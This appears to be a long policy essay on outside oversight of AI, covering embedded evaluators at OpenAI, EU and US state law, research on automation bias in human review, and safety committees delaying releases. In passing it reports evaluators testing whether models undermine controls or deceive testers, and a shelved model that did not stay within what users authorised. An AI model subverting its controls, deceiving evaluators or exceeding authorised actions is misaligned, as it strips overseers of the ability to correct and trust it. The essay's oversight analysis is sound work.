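- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, testing whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run.
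- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar problems.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results on models that only OpenAI's employees use, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the stage of development that most worries supporters of embedded evaluators. However, the full report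 will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

Transluce says this is not "employee-level" access. Apollo's evaluators may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, unless they involve the company first. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

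Apollo secured some useful protections. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can also explain publicly how the restrictions affected its conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He accepts that it plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, which requires only an independent auditor or evaluator and does not specify how much they may see.

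### What binding law adds

Companies can narrow or end voluntary access, but regulators can rely on legal powers. The laws differ mainly in what an outsider may do after finding a problem.

| Arrangement | The outsider | Report, change or halt |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires | Reports to the board committee |
| Embedded evaluators | METR, Apollo Research and others | Report, with limits on publication |
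| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Can require changes and have a model withdrawn from the EU market |
| Illinois, from 2028 | A safety auditor | Reports; an order would have to come from the state or a court |
| California's 2026 auditor laws | Auditors who pass a validation process | Validation alone gives no power over a company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A state office and the attorney general | The office receives reports; the attorney general can seek penalties |

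The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from the provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and ask for access to the source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures are called "requests", but under Article 101 a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the limit is €900 million. A provider that refuses access for an evaluation faces the same fine.

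The Commission's power is weaker before release, because the Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission could force a company to withdraw a model from sale in Europe, but it has no clear power to stop the company from training the next one in California.

US state laws mostly require disclosure. Lawfare notes that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act both exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. If reporting an incident honestly would delay a release by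 a month and cost $100 million in sales, as in the earlier hypothetical example, a $3 million penalty gives the company little reason to be honest.

Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits. California's new laws create a process to validate auditors. The two approaches would complement each other, since an audit requirement achieves little if anyone can claim to be an auditor. But they apply in different states, and neither gives auditors a veto.

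A state can also sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California filed a lawsuit against OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents in the suit that he said showed a "loss of control". A court could order changes if the state wins, but only after those incidents have occurred.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes internal risk management and independent evaluation. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published by The Decoder, reports that Amodei called in an earlier essay for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. He compared this system to the US aviation authority's aircraft inspections.

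### Auditors whom the company chooses

The companies choose most of these evaluators and decide what they see, which worries even some people who favour outside scrutiny. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent, but Julie Andersen Hill, dean of law at the University of Wyoming and an expert on bank regulation, considers it fundamentally different from this arrangement. Government examiners in a large bank can order it to stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its management. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, quotes her view that evaluators whom a company selects, restricts and may ignore look much like an internal compliance department.

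In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. A month later, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings. The new terms address part of his criticism, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

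Supporters reply that funding, at least, need not create a conflict of interest. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need fees from any one developer. Donations avoid the conflict only if the donors have no large stake in AI companies. Goodfire's independence is easier to question, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined.

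A regulator could remove the conflict of interest by charging every developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, goes further in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, proposing government supervisors inside each frontier laboratory with the power to make it correct faults. Because supervisors can grow close to the people they supervise, he would move senior examiners to another company every three years, whereas the US regulator of national banks allows five.

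Hill points out that bank supervisors with far greater powers have still failed to prevent major collapses. Hughes concedes that supervisors have sometimes identified a danger without acting on it. Legal authority would therefore help only if the regulator also hired people who understand the models and are willing to use their powers.

### Too few auditors, and no agreed test

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo's team at OpenAI has only six people. If a law required every large developer to have a thorough audit next year, there would soon not be enough qualified groups to do the work. Hiring big consultancies would add staff, but a firm that also sells services to AI companies has more to lose from a harsh report. Permanent supervision is also expensive, and Hill warns that it can favour large firms that can absorb the cost. Revenue thresholds protect small developers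 from some of this burden, although Lawfare reports that startups doubt they escape it in practice.

Outside auditors don't have to examine everything. They can check a random sample of test runs and spend most of their time on the few models with dangerous abilities. Because the company won't know beforehand which runs they will choose, it has a reason to keep all of its records in order.

The lack of an agreed standard is harder to answer. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW has tested unreleased models from several developers, warned in the CNBC report that a serious risk might appear only under a combination of conditions that evaluators never try. A clean audit report could then give a board more confidence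 than the tests justify.

Even without a common standard, an auditor can usefully check whether a company keeps its own promises. If a developer claims to monitor every internal agent, the auditor can count the agents without monitors. Apollo's assessment similarly sets out specific claims to test, such as that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. But a company that promises little will pass easily, so a regulator would eventually have to set a minimum. Hughes suggests a test modeled on bank stress tests, in which staff must take manual control or shut a system down in a scenario the company has not seen.

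### Secrets the public cannot check

Information that a company regards as a trade secret may also be essential evidence about risk. A description of a new training method could help rivals, but it might also explain why a model has started to deceive its testers. Publishing everything could also help attackers. Companies therefore have legitimate reasons to redact some information, and this makes it easy for them to hide embarrassing material too.

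Letting an outsider read the secret material and publish only the conclusions is a reasonable compromise. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR also read a draft of the company's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate in its review where non-public evidence affected its conclusions.

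Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR has to trust that Anthropic showed it everything relevant. An evaluator can report that a company refused a request, but may never know what to ask for. The Commission faces the same difficulty, although a provider that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information under Article 91 risks a fine. Anthropic and OpenAI risk mainly their reputations if they mislead an evaluator they invited.

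## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

An auditor who rereads 200 of Marc's loan refusals will learn how often one loan officer misses the model's errors. Researchers can test hundreds of people at once because, in an experiment, they know the right answer to every case and choose when the system is wrong. Their results matter to any organisation that relies on reviewers to reduce its residual risk.

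### Automation bias and what makes it worse

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, and others later documented it among doctors, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because a CT tool marked a harmless shadow. In an error of omission, a person misses something the system did not flag, as when a radiologist skims an unmarked scan and overlooks a small bleed.

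People also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that is right, often because it has raised too many false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises this research, then tests whether language models over-rely on software tools in a similar way. It describes the goal as trust that matches the system's real reliability. That is hard for a reviewer who has never seen the system's error rate.

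A heavy mental load makes automation bias worse, according to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera cited in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people also defer more when an output is hard to verify independently, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often than experts do. In an experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work. Marc's bank has built in this obstacle, because he can accept a refusal with one click but needs a manager's signature to override it.

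Explanations can increase reviewers' over-reliance on a system, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If the bank tells Ruth that two unpaid phone bills lowered Elena's score, she can check this with one call. A list of 40 weighted variables would look more thorough but give her nothing to check. Fluent text may also increase over-reliance by sounding more confident than the system's output warrants, although the studies covered in *Augmentation or erosion?* did not test this directly.

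### When review leaves more errors than it removes

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000 and corrects 40 of the errors, which leaves 60, but also overrides 45 outputs that were right. That makes 105 errors, five more than without the review. The organisation can truthfully report that its reviewer caught 40 mistakes, but it will not notice the 45 new ones unless someone also checks the overrides.

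Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers correct wrong outputs more often than they overturn right ones. For a yes-or-no decision, more than half of the overrides must therefore be right. Here only 40 of 85 (47%) are.

Whether review helps also depends on how often the system is wrong. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review helps if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, or equivalently if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. The reviewer in the example corrects 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs, a ratio of 8. If the system's error rate is 10%, the ratio has to exceed 9, so this reviewer would introduce more errors than they correct. The table shows the same reviewer working with three different systems.

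| System's errors in 1,000 cases | Reviewer corrects | Reviewer spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 300 | 120 | 35 | 215 |

This reviewer reduces the errors of the worst system but triples those of the best one. An organisation that switches to a more accurate model therefore can't assume that its old reviewers will still help, even if they work exactly as before.

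These counts give every error equal weight, but errors often aren't equally bad. Suppose the 100 errors are missed bleeds, while each wrong override gives a healthy patient an unnecessary second scan. If a hospital considers one missed bleed as bad as 20 unnecessary scans, review reduces the harm from the equivalent of 2,000 unnecessary scans to 1,245 (60 × 20 + 45), and the hospital should keep the reviewer. A risk assessment can include such a judgement, but it has to state the weights so that readers can tell whether the reviewers are worth having.

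### Risk scores and people who could not judge them

Judges in many US courts see a score estimating the risk that a defendant released before trial will commit a crime or fail to appear in court. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built such a score from the records of 47,141 defendants. They recruited 554 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant estimated the risk for 25 defendants and earned a bonus for accuracy. Only some participants, chosen at random, saw the score.

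Participants who saw the score were still less accurate than the score itself, which was only modestly accurate. Given one defendant who went on to break the conditions of release and one who did not, it rated the first as riskier about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants who were more confident in their own performance tended to do worse, and participants' opinion of the score's accuracy was unrelated to its actual accuracy.

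Review also introduced a racial bias, although some people list it as a protection against discrimination. The score did not use race, but participants saw each defendant's race, as judges do. When a score suggested raising a prediction, it influenced participants 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was black. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score did when the defendant was black.

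The participants were not judges, and *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) notes that people in such experiments only make predictions, whereas judges must decide what happens to someone. Real judges may be less deferential. In 2011 Kentucky made risk scores part of every pretrial release decision. According to research that Green and Chen cite, the scores recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, then gradually fell back. The judges often overrode the tool. The release rates don't show whether they were right to do so, but they are a reason to doubt that experts simply obey a score.

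### People judging a language model's answers

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Recchia and colleagues note that this shortfall disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. Combining people with AI tended to reduce accuracy in decisions and improve content creation.

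The most useful finding for an organisation is that adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both. So a reviewer is most likely to help when they have information the system lacks, as Ruth did after her phone calls.

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could catch a language model's mistakes. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own estimate, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four. Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model, compared with 75% for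 the model alone.

Participants appear to have lost those four points on questions the model had answered correctly. The model's direct answer was wrong 192 times, and participants got 72 of those questions right. But to score 71% overall, they must have failed on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly. This is similar to the invented reviewer, who fixed 40 answers and spoiled 45.

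Some participants were impressive at catching the model's mistakes. In 40 of the 72 conversations, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer by asking in several different ways. In another 20, the model gave arguments for the right answer, so the participants deserve less credit. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives people competently or is consistently wrong.

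Participants in the second study worked under much better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants first saw GPT-4's answer, and knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". One group also received research suggestions written by the model. That group scored 73% and the other 74%, while the model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

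Doing their own research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and even when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who reads a plausible answer about surgery can find several web pages that support parts of it, and may treat each one as proof of the whole answer.

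Ten other people did the same task without AI and averaged 73%. Two reached 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the model's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group is far too small to show that AI makes good researchers perform worse. But differences this large suggest that an organisation should test candidates before making them reviewers, rather than rely on job titles.

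### Doctors with wrong advice

The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how trained professionals handle AI mistakes. It gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes each to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

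Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given the planted errors. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Neither the course nor spending more than 12 minutes per case protected the second group. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show that the second group did worse than they would have done alone. Part of the gap may exist because good advice helped the first group.

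In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 223 health professionals completed a simulated diagnostic task. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below the measured baseline.

Experience helps reviewers catch the system's mistakes, but not much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

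| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An error rate of 12 in 40 after a perfect start is unusual, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes with a real product. But they show that a good run of results can make even very experienced readers accept errors they would probably have caught otherwise.

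Doctors can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. In terms of the arithmetic above, these doctors' problem was wrong overrides rather than automation bias.

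A randomised trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, had more encouraging results. It compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which shows that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments, because copying should have made the notes differ. The trial included no planted errors, so it does not show whether doctors would have noticed a mistake.

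*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Evidence of the bias was much weaker in studies that gave experts a task from their own work, and these included all four that found no bias. An organisation should therefore test its own reviewers on its own cases rather than copy an error rate from an online experiment into its risk assessment. It should do this even if its reviewers are experts, as the doctors in Pakistan were.

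### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The experiments at least gave participants a full description of each case. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims received no information about why a model had given a family a high risk score. From 2013 the tax administration used this self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors and fraud, and staff manually checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty also found that the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

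The administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay their entire allowance, in some cases tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model contributed to the errors, but the authorities also applied the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a whole year's benefit, and officials ran fraud investigations that did not depend on the model.

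But the review could hardly have corrected the model's mistakes. An official who knows only that a file is high-risk will look for something wrong with it, and most long files contain some small flaw. Finding one would seem to confirm the score, much as web pages seemed to confirm GPT-4's wrong answers. If the screen had shown "applicant is not a Dutch national" as a reason, an official could have objected or at least discounted the score.

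Reviewing only the flagged files also distorts what an organisation learns. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 parents, and both make paperwork mistakes in 10% of their applications. If officials check 300 files from one group and 100 from the other, they will find about 30 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. In the records, the first group then appears to make three times as many mistakes, and a model trained on those records may send even more of that group's files for review.

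### The sceptics' case

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposed laws and guidance documents that address the role of people in decisions governments make with algorithms. They included the GDPR, Canada's directive and a Washington State law on facial recognition. He found two flaws.

According to the great majority of the research, people cannot reliably do what oversight policies ask of them. Lawmakers justify oversight by appealing to rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that it protects either. In official documents, mentions of research on how people use algorithms usually come with doubts, especially about over-reliance.

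This leads to the other flaw. A government that could not defend a fully automated decision can make the same decision acceptable by adding a person, even if that person changes nothing. Green therefore thinks that oversight rules can do more harm than no rules, because they give the public a false sense of security, draw attention away from whether the algorithm is fit for the task, and let agencies and suppliers shift blame for harm to the employee who approved the output. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

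The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of such an employee a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system and its designers. She developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. If a newspaper discovered that the bank had refused hundreds of people like Elena, the bank could truthfully say that Marc had personally confirmed each refusal, without mentioning that he had 90 seconds for each.

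Green proposes moving the main burden of oversight from the individual reviewer to the institution, in two stages. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone or stop using them.

1. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it must explain in writing why the algorithm is appropriate. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, the agency must not use it, even with a person in the loop. The agency also needs evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.
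2. The agency publishes this justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic process has approved it.

Under the usual rules, an agency can use a doubtful algorithm as long as a person checks the output, but under Green's rules it would first have to show that the check catches errors. Dutch tax officials would have had to show how often staff cleared families whom the model had wrongly flagged, and the design seems very unlikely to have passed that test.

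Green's proposal would delay useful tools until they had both the evidence and the approval, and a small town may not have the staff to run an experiment on its own social workers. Democratic approval also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the Dutch parliament itself passed the harsh benefits law. The proposal would also be hard to apply to a private bank, which has no public process for approving its lending models, although the bank's governance council could still demand the evidence.

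### What imperfect review still offers

Even if supporters of human review accept all of these experiments, they can argue that review should also give people like Elena reasons for decisions and a chance to object, which error counts don't measure. A slightly more accurate system might still be worse for her if nobody could question it, because she could do nothing about its mistakes.

The experiments also leave out much of what a good reviewer does. Green and Chen's participants saw the same five facts about each defendant that the score used, plus race and gender, but unlike Ruth, they could not ask for more. An appeal is a particularly good time to gather new information because the applicant knows what is wrong in the file and has a strong reason to say so.

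Sceptics can reply that this defends Ruth but not Marc. Appeals also fail if the people who decide them apply the same bad rule. Dutch parents had a right to appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the practice of recovering the whole allowance. Naming a reviewer makes an organisation more accountable only if investigators also ask who set the reviewer's targets. Otherwise the reviewer just takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

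The two positions are closer than they seem. Green accepts that decisions about individuals need human discretion, but he objects to treating that discretion as a safeguard without testing it. The legal test of meaningful review requires reviewers to have authority and competence. This rules out the worst arrangements, but a reviewer who meets the test can still increase the number of errors from 100 to 105.

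### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Planted errors.** An organisation can add outputs it knows are wrong to a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security software does this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The trial in Pakistan also used this method, which is the cheapest way to produce the kind of evidence Green asks for.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for objects in images. The participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If a system is right 99% of the time, its reviewers are also looking for something that appears in one case out of a hundred, and planting errors makes errors more common.

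If Marc catches 8 of 20 planted errors, his true rate could be from about 19% to 64%, so the bank needs more cases or several reviewers' results to learn much. With 80 of 200, the range narrows to 33% to 47%. The bank also has to mix in outputs it knows are right, because with planted errors alone it can measure only how many mistakes a reviewer catches, not how many correct outputs they wrongly override. The bank must also remove every planted error before it reaches a customer.

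**Judging before seeing the output.** Having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the system's reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification before they saw an AI's suggestion, and in both groups fewer than 10% then switched to a wrong suggestion. The study did not measure errors of omission.

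Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study also gave an estimate first, though, and still ended up less accurate than the model. Committing early seems to protect people who have a well-founded opinion. People who are only guessing have little reason to stick to their guess, and if they do, they may override a system that is right. The method also uses up most of the time the system was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for a few important cases.

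A variant that takes fewer resources is to show the reviewer the best argument for each possible answer. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, this made participants more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong but did not significantly improve their results overall.

**Limits on workload.** Since a heavy load makes automation bias worse, a cap on daily cases should help, and Marc's 300 would be a good place to start. But we can't tell from research on mental load where to set the cap, and more time is not enough by itself. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case and the freelancers about 20, yet the planted errors and the wrong answers still misled many of them. An organisation could vary the cap, plant errors at each level and see when the catch rate stops improving. It should also make overriding as easy as accepting, an inexpensive change that directly addresses the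 problem of effort.

If the system can flag its uncertain outputs, people can review only those. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example are uncertain, and that they contain 60 of the 100 errors. The same reviewer, who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right outputs, now fixes 24 errors and spoils 7 right outputs. That leaves 83 errors instead of 105, and the reviewer checks a fifth as many cases. The reviewer is no better than before, but errors now make up 30% of the cases reviewed instead of 10%, so the overrides remove more errors than they add.

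*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the judgements of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because they saw the accuracy figure and the ratings together, the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

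Both methods depend on the warning being right. In the example, 40 errors are among the 800 cases in which the system was confident, and no reviewer will see them. These may well be the worst errors, such as the small bleeds that the CT tool misses on every scan from the new machine. Other language models may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT and fail to flag a wrong diagnosis.

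## Do councils and committees stop anything?

A bank can test Marc by planting errors in his queue, but a committee that reviews a few AI models a year makes too few decisions to be tested that way. The evidence on councils comes from their decisions on real proposals, which most organisations keep private. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an exception, partly because its chair had to describe its work in court.

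### What would count as influence

Refusals, conditions and delays count as influence, and a council's minutes record them. But a council can also have an effect without deciding anything. A team may withdraw a proposal after a few hard questions, or never submit it because it expects the council to reject it. Withdrawals appear only if someone logs them, and unsubmitted proposals leave no record.

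A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how many bad tools a council stops. Suppose two employers each have 100 ideas for AI tools, 30 of them bad. At the first, teams know that the council reads proposals closely, so they drop 25 of the bad ideas themselves. The council receives 75 proposals and refuses four of the five bad ones, a rate of about 5%. At the second, teams submit all 100, and a council that barely reads them happens to refuse four bad ones, a rate of 4%. The rates are nearly the same, but the first employer ends up with one bad tool and the second with 26.

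A high refusal rate is also ambiguous, because the council may be strict or its rules may be so unclear that teams waste months on proposals that could never pass.

A better way to judge a committee's influence is to compare each proposal as the team first wrote it with the version that went ahead. The New South Wales committee wanted changes to every project it passed in its first year, so it seems to have influence, provided the changes mattered and the agencies made them. Delays need the same check, because a model can come out three weeks late with the same safeguards.

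It can also be hard to tell whether advisers caused a decision. In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely postponed an erotic feature for ChatGPT. The Daily Perspective, a small news site that has since closed, reported in *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) that advisers had warned it could become a "suicide coach", and that the age checks made too many errors. But investors and staff also objected, and the company had other priorities. The advisers may have settled the matter, or they may have given management good reasons for something it already wanted to do.

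### Two formal delays at OpenAI

Sam Altman was one of the four leaders of the safety committee OpenAI set up in May 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. He did not join the independent committee that replaced it that September. Peters reported in The Verge that the new committee gained the authority, shared with the full board, to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

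Zico Kolter, the chair, testified about how the committee had used this authority in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. Kolter said the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back. Lopatto and Field also reported the formal delays in their trial coverage for The Verge.

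Kolter's account is the strongest public evidence that a safety committee has changed what a frontier developer did. Even the campaigners, who regard OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation as a major loss for the public, rate the company "compliant" on the committee's power to halt releases. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they would find hard to accept.

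Kolter mentions a final review, so the committee may have to consent to each release, which would be a stronger power than halting one. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, writes that the committee has the final say on new models such as GPT-6 Astra. Not For Private Gain similarly describes a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. If these accounts are right, the committee has more power than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests.

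OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which actions need approval. Starting a large training run, for example, might count as a safety decision or as ordinary research. The campaigners have asked OpenAI to release the contract's wording and the nonprofit board's written resolution on the committee's authority, neither of which should contain technical secrets.

### Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

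On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating.

If Сизов is right about who had the final say, the committee cleared Astra before OpenAI added a standard for Critical models to its framework. Members could still have refused, but those with doubts would have had no standard to judge the safeguards against, and management could have replied that they were the best anyone had designed. A written standard would also have protected management from a committee that kept asking for more.

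Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards when it needed them. It also points out that the framework was 17 months old, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. The framework still describes OpenAI's structure from before the reorganisation and omits the committee's power to require safeguards.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and limited the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work defending computer systems.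 These measures did place conditions on the release, but it isn't clear who asked for them.

Astra was also late. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release slipped by some weeks because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because OpenAI then took extra time over safety. The spokesperson didn't credit the committee, though it may have insisted on the extra time.

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised. OpenAI has since given its own account of holding the model back, but it is still unclear whether management, the Safety Advisory Group or the committee made the decision.

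| What OpenAI held up | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, before May 2026 | Unknown | The committee asked for the delay |
| Astra's release, August 2026 | Some weeks | OpenAI; the committee's part is unknown |
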